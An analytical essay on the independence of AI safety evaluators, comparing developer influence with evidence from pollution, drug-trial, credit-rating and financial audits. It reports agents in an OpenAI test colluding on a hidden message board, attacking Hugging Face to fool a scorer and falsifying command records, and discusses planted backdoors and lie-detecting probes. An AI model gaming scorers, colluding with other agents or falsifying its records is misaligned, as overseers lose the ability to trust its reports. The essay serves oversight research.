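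They are weaker evidence against a bias towards alarm, since a donor who fears AI might be glad to read them. But the same work also contains reassuring conclusions. METR judged that agents could not hide a large unauthorised operation if the company actively investigated, and it knew of no agents that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. An evaluator that publishes both alarming and reassuring results can still be biased, but anyone who alleges bias then has to say which results are wrong.

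### Whether the ties changed a finding

The ties clearly exist, and much of the evidence comes from the evaluators' own disclosures. It is less certain what the ties mean. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that Coefficient's grant to RAND would end up at METR, but admits that this can't be proved.

There is also decent evidence that the ties look bad. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies, and METR discloses its staff's social ties, which it would not do if it thought them irrelevant to readers. Bak-Coleman and METR both appeal to what a reasonable outsider would think, but they have to guess, because nobody seems to have asked the public how the ties look.

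The dispute has produced no evidence that a donor changed a finding. Bak-Coleman doesn't identify such a case in the November essay, and says its point is the structure, not what individuals did or intended. The later post names evaluators who had worked for a company or were discussing a job there, but those cases show conflicts of interest, not altered results.

The best evidence of influence comes from METR's report on four developers in early 2026, and it shows influence by the companies rather than the donors. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected how it designed the exercise. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. METR contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were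 neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

Leaving out a weak claim may be ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons is a greater loss because a reader may well want to know which of the four companies is the least careful. The report would probably have been somewhat different if METR had not needed the companies' goodwill, even though none of them had paid METR. There is no similar admission about donors, and their influence would be harder to detect. Medical researchers can compare hundreds of trials with different sponsors, but there are still too few evaluations of the same AI model by differently funded teams to make such a comparison.

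## Does the payer change the finding?

Teams with different funders have rarely tested the same AI model, so most of the evidence on how payment affects findings comes from older fields such as factory inspection, drug testing and bond rating. A simple model of an auditor's incentives makes that evidence easier to interpret.

### When it pays to shade a report

Shading a report means making it more favourable than the evidence justifies. For an auditor who cares only about money, shading pays when

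(difference in the chance of keeping the client) × (value of the contract) > (chance of detection) × (loss if caught).

Suppose a client will renew an auditor's $50 million contract with probability 0.9 after a lenient report and 0.5 after an honest one. Writing the lenient report gives the auditor an expected gain of (0.9 − 0.5) × $50 million = $20 million. If the auditor has a 5% chance of getting caught, which would cost $100 million in fines and lost business, the expected penalty is only 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million.

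If a regulator assigned auditors at random, the report would no longer affect who got the next contract, so the difference of 0.4 and the expected gain would both fall to zero. Re-checking instead raises the expected penalty. If a second team repeats enough of the measurements to bring the chance of detection to 20%, the expected penalty reaches $20 million and shading no longer pays. But a client can still offer an assigned auditor a bribe or consulting work, and a re-check catches only errors that a second measurement can reveal.

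The model also assumes that auditors know when they are shading their findings. The psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A larger fine does little to deter an auditor who believes the lenient reading is correct.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year, and each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The existing system had some safeguards. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

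Plants under this system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. To check, the researchers had engineering colleges repeat the measurements unannounced. The colleges found 59% of readings for airborne particles above the legal limit, while the auditors had reported only 7%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

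The researchers chose about half the plants at random for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and had the colleges re-check 20% of the readings. In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings most closely matched the colleges'.

False reports of compliance fell from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

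Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system also enlarged the average effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

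Because a lottery decided which plants got the new system, the experiment shows that the whole package made auditors more truthful. It doesn't isolate the effect of payment, since the researchers changed auditor assignment, the source and size of the fee, and re-checking at the same time. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no re-checks, and plants that chose their own auditors would still seek out those known for leniency, whoever paid the fee.

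The introduction of accuracy bonuses gives some evidence about the separate parts of the new system. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported under that system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. The plants had neither chosen nor paid these auditors for the previous year, so some inaccuracy apparently remained even without the client's money, perhaps because measuring pollution properly is hard work. This comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

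### Drug and device trials

Medicine has far more studies of sponsorship. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored trials with trials that had other sponsors. Manufacturers' trials were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 other trials found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 manufacturers' trials would.

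The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. For harmful side effects, they had only four papers and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

Poor technique doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The two groups of trials did about equally well on randomising patients, keeping track of them and reporting all the planned outcomes. Manufacturers' trials were better at hiding from patients and doctors which treatment each patient had received, but their conclusions agreed with their results less often. A company can also get a favourable result from a technically sound trial by choosing a weak rival treatment, much as Larkfield got a favourable report by choosing the ten-day test.

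Because these studies are observational, they can't rule out an innocent explanation. Companies drop many drugs that look unpromising, so the ones they pay to test may really be better. A 2006 review by Stephan Heres and colleagues covered trials that compared one company's antipsychotic drug directly with another's. In about 90% of the trials with a company sponsor, the sponsor's drug came out ahead. For some pairs of drugs, the winner changed with the sponsor, so a real difference in quality can't explain both results.

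That is close to the counterfactual test of whether a finding is decoupled, because the drugs stay the same while the funder's interest reverses. The match is imperfect because the trials used different doses and patients. Each trial could have been accurate about the comparison it made, but its sponsor had a say in choosing that comparison.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For a few years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

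*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. That cut the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974.

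The comparison with Moody's rules out causes that would have affected both agencies, such as a recession. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain. The incentive model predicts this pattern, whereas a general change in S&P's methods should have raised other ratings too.

A higher rating may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and predicted them sooner. Their more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher issuer profits later. The paper's explanation is that issuers share more private information with agencies they have contracts with. If so, changing the payer changed the findings partly by improving the evidence behind them. AI developers could argue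 that the evaluators they hire also get better evidence, although a developer can share its records without paying anyone.

Regulation may also have affected the quality of credit ratings. In June 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that tied the capital securities firms had to hold to the ratings of a few recognised agencies, so issuers needed those agencies whether or not their ratings were any good. In *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014) found that companies with a given Moody's rating were more likely to default if they were rated after the rule than before it. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so a change of payer can't explain this. Behr and colleagues conclude that the rule mattered more than S&P's switch to charging issuers.

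Their result explains a general decline in quality better than it explains why S&P caught up with Moody's, because both agencies received the same official status. It also shows how much the right side of the inequality matters, because an agency with guaranteed customers loses less when a rating turns out to be wrong. A law that required AI developers to choose among two or three approved auditors could weaken the auditors' incentives in the same way.

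In more recent comparisons, neither investor-paid nor issuer-paid ratings are consistently better. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) report that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Ratings from Fitch, which issuers pay, were less strict than Egan-Jones's and no more accurate. Differences between agencies, such as size and skill, may hide or outweigh any effect of who pays.

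Ownership may matter as well. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, compared Moody's ratings with S&P's from 2001 to 2010, when Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's. Moody's rated companies in which these two shareholders had important investments more favorably than S&P did, and the difference grew with the size and duration of the investment. Issuers paid both agencies, so the fee arrangement doesn't explain the difference. This gives some reason to worry about AI evaluators whose donors own shares in developers, though a large shareholder has more power over a company than a donor usually has over a charity.

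Theory also suggests that payment is only part of the problem. In Cole and Cooley's model, in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, issuer-paid ratings work well if disclosure is compulsory but mislead investors if it isn't. An issuer that can buy several ratings and publish only the best has the same advantage as a developer that published only the best of its Chatbot Arena scores.

### Company audits since 2002

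Defenders of developer-paid AI audits often point to financial auditing, where the client still pays. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the oversight board and the five-year limit on lead partners. It also stopped American auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Researchers have since looked for harm from fees and long relationships between auditors and clients, and have often found little.

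Researchers often measure an auditor's dependence on a client by the fees the auditor earns from that client for non-audit work. Past research doesn't clearly show that these fees make audits worse, though people tend to think less of an audit when the fees are high. In *Is non-audit services a suitable proxy for auditor independence*, Anandarajan, Kleinman and Palmon ask whether the fees still measure dependence now that the law restricts which services an auditor can sell. If the law removed the most harmful services, a study of the rest would find little effect even if the original danger was real.

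Some evidence fits that explanation. Among audit firms outside the four largest, clients whose fees mattered more to their auditor reported more aggressive profit figures before the Act, but not after it. In the model's terms, the client could still take away its fee, but inspections and penalties had made it riskier for the auditor to give in. Other events in those years may also have contributed, including the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which frightened the whole profession.

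Rotation has the most thorough test. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz used confidential data from the accounting oversight board for 2008 to 2014. The sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes, according to the trade publication CPA Practice Advisor. On average, they found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little sign that a new partner brought a fresh look. After a change, auditors worked longer hours for lower fees, but both effects later reversed. Firms also had the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one, which would make the change less abrupt.

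This is mildly reassuring about the risk that embedded AI evaluators might grow too friendly with their hosts, but only over a few years, because the rotation rule kept longer relationships out of the data. The study provides almost no evidence about payment, because the client pays the same firm before and after the partner changes, and the new partner has as much reason to keep the client happy as the old one had.

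Studies of ordinary American audits can't compare clients that pay with clients that don't, because they all pay. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Financial auditing since 2002 gives reason to think that strict inspection can contain much of the pressure from a paying client, but without that comparison it can't show how much better or worse audits would be if someone else paid.

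*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), a working paper, states that the oversight board reviewed the study for non-public information but not for its results. A regulator holding AI audit files could usefully give researchers access on the same terms.

### Industry money in AI research

Technology companies also pay for much academic research on AI, including some that evaluators and regulators rely on. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) traced the funding acknowledged in 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or charitable funding and 2% of papers with no stated funding.

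Counting authors' employers gives a higher figure for industry involvement than counting acknowledged grants. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers on language technology had an author with an industry affiliation, rising to more than a third in 2024. The field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for or received money from a large technology company.

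These figures measure how common the ties are, not whether they alter results. Highly cited papers may come from companies because companies have more computing power and can hire strong researchers. The ties make it harder to study influence, because a comparison needs a group of researchers without such ties.

Research on social media gives a better idea of how influence might work. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading general science journals. It found that 49% had authors with ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules, but readers could learn of a tie from only 20% of the papers.

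Papers with such ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how platforms shape what spreads. Even if every one of those papers were correct, the literature as a whole would still focus more on users' mistakes than on the companies' products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that the money caused this imbalance. Companies may have supported people who already preferred those subjects.

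They also checked journal editors' CVs against public records and found that only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in those records. A study that wrongly counts many funded researchers as independent will tend to underestimate the difference between the two groups. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI evaluators.

### Whether anyone has compared AI evaluations directly

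No published study appears to compare the findings of developer-funded and other evaluations of the same AI models. The closest is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which found that outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. In interviews, developers said they gave low priority to reporting on matters such as costs and labour unless it helped sell the product or meet a legal requirement.

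This is decent evidence that a company's interests affect what it reports about itself. But the study scored how thoroughly people reported on each subject, not whether two evaluators of the same model disagreed. The dispute over independence centres on evaluations that METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute carried out with developers, and the study left these out because they dealt with other subjects, such as biological weapons.

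There may be too few AI evaluations for the kind of comparison medical researchers make. Suppose half of independently funded evaluations were favourable, and developers' money raised the share by as much as sponsorship did in the drug trials, to 63.5%. Researchers would need about 200 evaluations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 75 system cards in the recent study of evaluators' funders cited only about 166 outside evaluations, and those tested many different things.

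### What carries over to AI

The incentive to please a client is probably stronger in AI, because there are few clients and a contract may also bring consulting work or the hope of a job. Random assignment would remove the reward of a renewed contract, but not the others.

One advantage of a small market is that a regulator could afford to re-check an evaluation at every leading developer, rather than only a fifth of the readings. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that auditors may guard their reputations better when there are few of them, though they add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without oversight.

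Re-checking can show that a report is wrong only if there is a standard to judge it by. A college in Gujarat could show that a reading was above 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. A second team at Larkfield could repeat the attack on the model's safeguards and confirm that it works about once in 1,000 attempts, but it couldn't prove that the first team was wrong to call that rate acceptable. An evaluator who wanted to please Larkfield would therefore do better to bias the judgment than misreport the number. If the chance of detecting a generous judgment is 1%, the expected penalty in the example falls from $5 million to $1 million. Setting the threshold for an acceptable rate before the test would leave less room for such bias.

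Errors in estimating rare risks also come to light more slowly. The typical re-check in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit, and bond investors eventually learn which companies default. Users noticed within days that OpenAI's GPT-4o update was too flattering. But an evaluator or insurer who greatly underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe could easily go a decade without any event exposing the mistake.

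One way around this is to create cases where the answer is already known. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes what is being inspected and checks whether the inspector reports the change. A regulator could arrange for a few of a developer's engineers to plant a fault in a copy of a model, such as a phrase that switches off its safeguards, and give the copy to evaluators as an ordinary assignment. The evaluators and the staff who deal with them would have to be unaware of the fault.

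If the regulator also chose at random whether the developer or a common fund paid each team, the difference in how often the two groups reported the fault would measure the effect of the payer alone, which the Gujarat experiment could not isolate. About 35 tests in each group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Gujarat, where false reports fell from 29% to 5%.

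## Does control of access and publication bring the influence back?

Planting faults in test models could show how the payer affects a review, but METR takes no payment from the companies it examines. This would be enough to separate its findings from those companies' interests if money were the only way to influence a review. Critics claim that an unpaid reviewer still depends on the developer when the developer decides what the reviewer may see and say.

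In the model of when a reviewer gains from shading a report, an unpaid reviewer has no contract to lose, so the expected gain from leniency should be zero. But the reviewer also wants to be invited back, because an evaluator without access to unreleased models has much less to study, and its donors and recruits may go elsewhere. If the value of continued access replaces the value of the contract, the reviewer can again gain from shading. Control of publication gives a developer more direct influence, because a developer that can edit a report doesn't need the reviewer to shade it.

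### The negotiations over publication

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for its assessors, in a document that also mentioned the need to protect confidential information. On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately been asking evaluators for much more control than their public statements suggested.

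The companies mainly feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to a rival. The fear is reasonable, since an embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its models. Measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Both measures would protect secrets but somewhat weaken the review. Staff are less likely to criticise their employer in front of a colleague, which is why the Forum asks for private conversations in its letter. How much the second measure would weaken the review depends on whether it applies to people or to organisations. METR had a team at Anthropic from 12 August and investigators at OpenAI on 15 and 16 August. It would have had to give up one of those projects under a ban on organisations, but not necessarily under a ban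 on individuals.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. The story therefore describes bargaining positions, which may differ from the final terms.

Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all its evaluators. It said that those it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new organisations until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it usually cuts confidential details and lets evaluators tell readers when the cuts are large.

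Anthropic concedes a good deal in its answer. A new evaluator whose first reports need approval will learn what Anthropic accepts before it can publish without approval. Anthropic's description of its established partners is also too generous, given how much evidence it cut from METR's October report on the company's research.

Two accounts of the Reuters story disagree about what the contracts allow. Stan writes that one contract lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that some contracts forbid this. Radar Digital's version is more plausible, because companies that had already given up the right to block publication would have had little left to negotiate.

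### What METR could establish at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can find out under a developer's terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The attack began during a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents had to break into software through a given flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Agents also developed ways to falsify the records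 of their commands, and roughly 7% of the records METR examined showed at least small traces of this.

METR reached these findings only because OpenAI kept adding data. On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more when they asked. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they asked for a much more complete set, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap in the report. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the data would take substantial time.

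On the second visit, METR measured the gap. It took 15 messages about the attack from a random sample and looked for the agents that had written them, but initially found only three in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated this with about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%. The company then collected a nearly complete set of about 1,200 transcripts, overlapping with the earlier ones, and invited the team back. This time METR traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a likely author. It also learned for the first time that the agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their records.

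The right to publish a limitation seems to have helped here. OpenAI had agreed to a report that would describe which data was missing, and then supplied most of that data before publication. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why. It may have needed the same transcripts for its own inquiry, but a reviewer with no right to mention the missing data would have had less bargaining power.

OpenAI had more control over the questions. The agreement listed seven questions about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the planned repairs would work. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that their intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. Both the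 message boards and the continued intrusion were out of scope. An investigator free to choose the questions would surely have asked whether the company had missed a warning in May.

METR also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn from research use, and could not search the company's systems itself. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a LessWrong post, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American air crashes. METR was more positive. It described OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. The two views are compatible. OpenAI had no duty to admit anyone and gave METR far more access than most companies give outsiders, but much less than a crash investigator can demand.

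OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in METR's private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It also changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after OpenAI commented. METR stood by its substantive claims, but it acknowledged in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgment during drafting and editing.

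The main counts were probably independent of OpenAI's interests, since the company is very unlikely to have wanted a finding that 700 of its agents had joined an attack. The choice of questions was not independent of those interests, and the tone may not have been either.

### How confidentiality review reaches the conclusions

A company can influence what readers conclude without changing a reviewer's conclusions. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information the companies consider most valuable can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk. For example, the amount of computing behind a model may be both a commercial secret and evidence of how fast its abilities will grow.

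Suppose a reviewer makes 20 findings, ten favourable to the developer and ten unfavourable. Four of each involve something the developer could call a trade secret. If the developer cuts all eight, readers see six of each kind. If it waives secrecy for the favourable findings and cuts only the four unfavourable ones, readers see ten favourable and six unfavourable, so the unfavourable share falls from 50% to 37.5%. The developer can defend each of the four cuts, and every remaining sentence is true.

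Narrow grounds for redaction make this harder. If a company may redact only what would help an attacker, a reviewer can dispute whether a passage would cause that harm. A rule that allows redaction of any non-public information leaves no such argument, since nearly everything a reviewer learns inside a company is non-public. The Forum's letter accepts redaction to protect intellectual property, which is a broader ground than the first and narrower than the second.

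A deadline stops a developer from holding back a report indefinitely by never finishing its comments. American universities commonly give a company that sponsors research 30 to 60 days to check for confidential material, after which the researchers may publish. OpenAI answered each of METR's drafts within five days, so the lack of a deadline probably did little harm in that case. Even 30 days can be too long for an evaluation before a release. Larkfield, for example, launched before the report appeared.

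Marked redactions let readers see that something is missing. METR also states, at the top of its report, whether the missing material mattered. But readers who learn that something important is gone still can't tell whether it was reassuring or alarming. Reviewers could usually say which it was without revealing the secret, and could publish the number of cuts of each kind. In the example, readers would then know that the developer had cut four unfavourable findings and no favourable ones.

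None of these terms resolves a disagreement between a reviewer and a developer about what is secret. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator decides such disputes when researchers request data. Private evaluators have no equivalent regulator, so the developer decides unless the contract names someone else.

### How much access an audit needs

When developers refuse access, reviewers often have a weaker test, but how much weaker depends on what they are looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this effect in three simulated audits. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and its size, which they used as a measure of computing power.

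At the lowest level, the probe had access to only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical scores or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, which perform the intermediate calculations between input and answer, starting with the layer nearest the answer.

The simplest audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The second looked for cheating by the developer, which sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Each of these two audits used well over a thousand small models. The third looked for lies in the replies of four large language models.

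The measure for the fairness audit is the average error in the estimated gap. For the other two, it is the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Audit | More access | More data | More computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
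| Swapped answers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Helps little beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | First visible hidden layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | A probe 25 times as large adds at most 0.035 |

Data matters most in a fairness audit because the gap between groups is a difference in the model's answers. An auditor mainly needs enough of those answers, and seeing inside the model would add little. Suppose a model answers yes half the time in each group, and an auditor compares the averages. With two queries per group, the standard error of the gap is √(0.25/2 + 0.25/2) = 0.5, which makes the estimate almost useless. With 50 per group, it is 0.1.

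An auditor looking for swapped answers needs access to the model's internals. A yes or no doesn't show which input produced it, and probes given only the answers did no better than guessing, however much data or computing they used. This audit is the most relevant one when a developer wants to deceive its reviewer, and the developer can defeat it by limiting access.

In detecting lies, more data can partly make up for less access to a model's inner workings. Probes given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while those given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92. Probes given both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. A developer that refused to expose a model's inner workings could therefore offer reviewers more transcripts to partly compensate, although how many would be needed varied between models.

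These experiments are small. The models in the first two audits took only five inputs, and the researchers knew the right answers, which real auditors don't. "Access" also meant access to a model's calculations, whereas METR's work at OpenAI depended more on transcripts and conversations with staff. The study does show, consistent with METR's experience, that a developer can weaken a review by limiting data as well as by restricting access to the model.

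Full access doesn't guarantee a good finding either, a point that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. In tests by Goyal and colleagues, the probes with the most access and data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one, the probes scored close to 0.5 for two of the models. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes learned details peculiar to the lies they were trained on. An auditor with complete access and the wrong detector could therefore honestly report that a model had told no lies when it had.

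METR had a similar problem with its 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. No one could read them all in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. Even if a developer truthfully announces that reviewers saw everything, readers still need to know what the reviewers tested, how they tested it, and what they might have missed.

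### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers inside a company get much of their information from its employees. During its three visits to OpenAI, METR spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

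Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three researchers denied mishandling sensitive information in an open letter on 8 October to the company's safety committees and other oversight bodies. They worried that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak as openly as before, and they asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

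Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said the company had cited how he communicated with METR as its reason for firing him. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him more detail. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

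OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe what the three had shared.

An employer can reasonably dismiss staff who pass on secrets, and OpenAI may be unable to prove its case publicly without revealing the secrets. The researchers' account is also plausible, because their work required them to share information with outsiders and the limits may have been unclear. They may even have broken a written policy by sharing information that was useful for judging risk. The dispute probably does not concern anything in METR's published report, since OpenAI had the chance to remove non-public material from it.

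Judging whether the decision was independent of OpenAI's interests requires knowing how the company treats employees who share equally sensitive information that makes it look good. The public has only two incompatible statements to go on, but a person outside the management line who could read the messages and compare them with earlier cases might be able to tell.

The dismissals could affect later reviews whichever side is right. Employees who don't know what they could be fired for telling an evaluator will probably say less. The evaluator could then get all the access promised in its contract and still be poorly informed. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report certain serious dangers to state or federal authorities, or to managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but it doesn't name private evaluators such as METR. Agreeing on written rules before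 a review about what staff may tell the evaluator would protect the company's secrets and its employees better than arguing about it afterwards.

### The departures from OpenAI's economic research team

A company that employs its own researchers can control publication by choosing which studies to release, without redacting anything. In September 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026), his farewell message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company. In December 2025 WIRED reported that at least two members of the economic research team had left, and that people familiar with the matter thought OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms.

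OpenAI disputed that account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but was also responsible for building solutions, because it was releasing the technology. A spokesperson told WIRED that the team studied disruptions as well as benefits.

Both sides could point to published work. In 2023 OpenAI researchers helped estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, a worrying result. The large study of ChatGPT conversations, which Cunningham co-wrote, appeared in the month he left and described mostly everyday uses. Two papers are too few to show a change of policy, and the second may have been about a different question.

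OpenAI paid the economists, so their case doesn't separate control of publication from payment as cleanly as METR's does. But OpenAI was already paying them before the tension grew, and if the people who left are right, the company later became less willing to publish. The allegation is that OpenAI held back unwelcome results. Nobody has publicly accused it of falsifying any. Outsiders could test the allegation only with a list of the studies its economists had started, including unpublished ones.

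### Evidence that would settle the matter

Published contracts would be the easiest evidence to obtain. They would show whether a developer may approve a report or only remove certain facts, how long it has to do so, and who decides disputes. They would also settle what the contract Reuters saw allows. Companies could publish the clauses on editorial control and leave out security arrangements.

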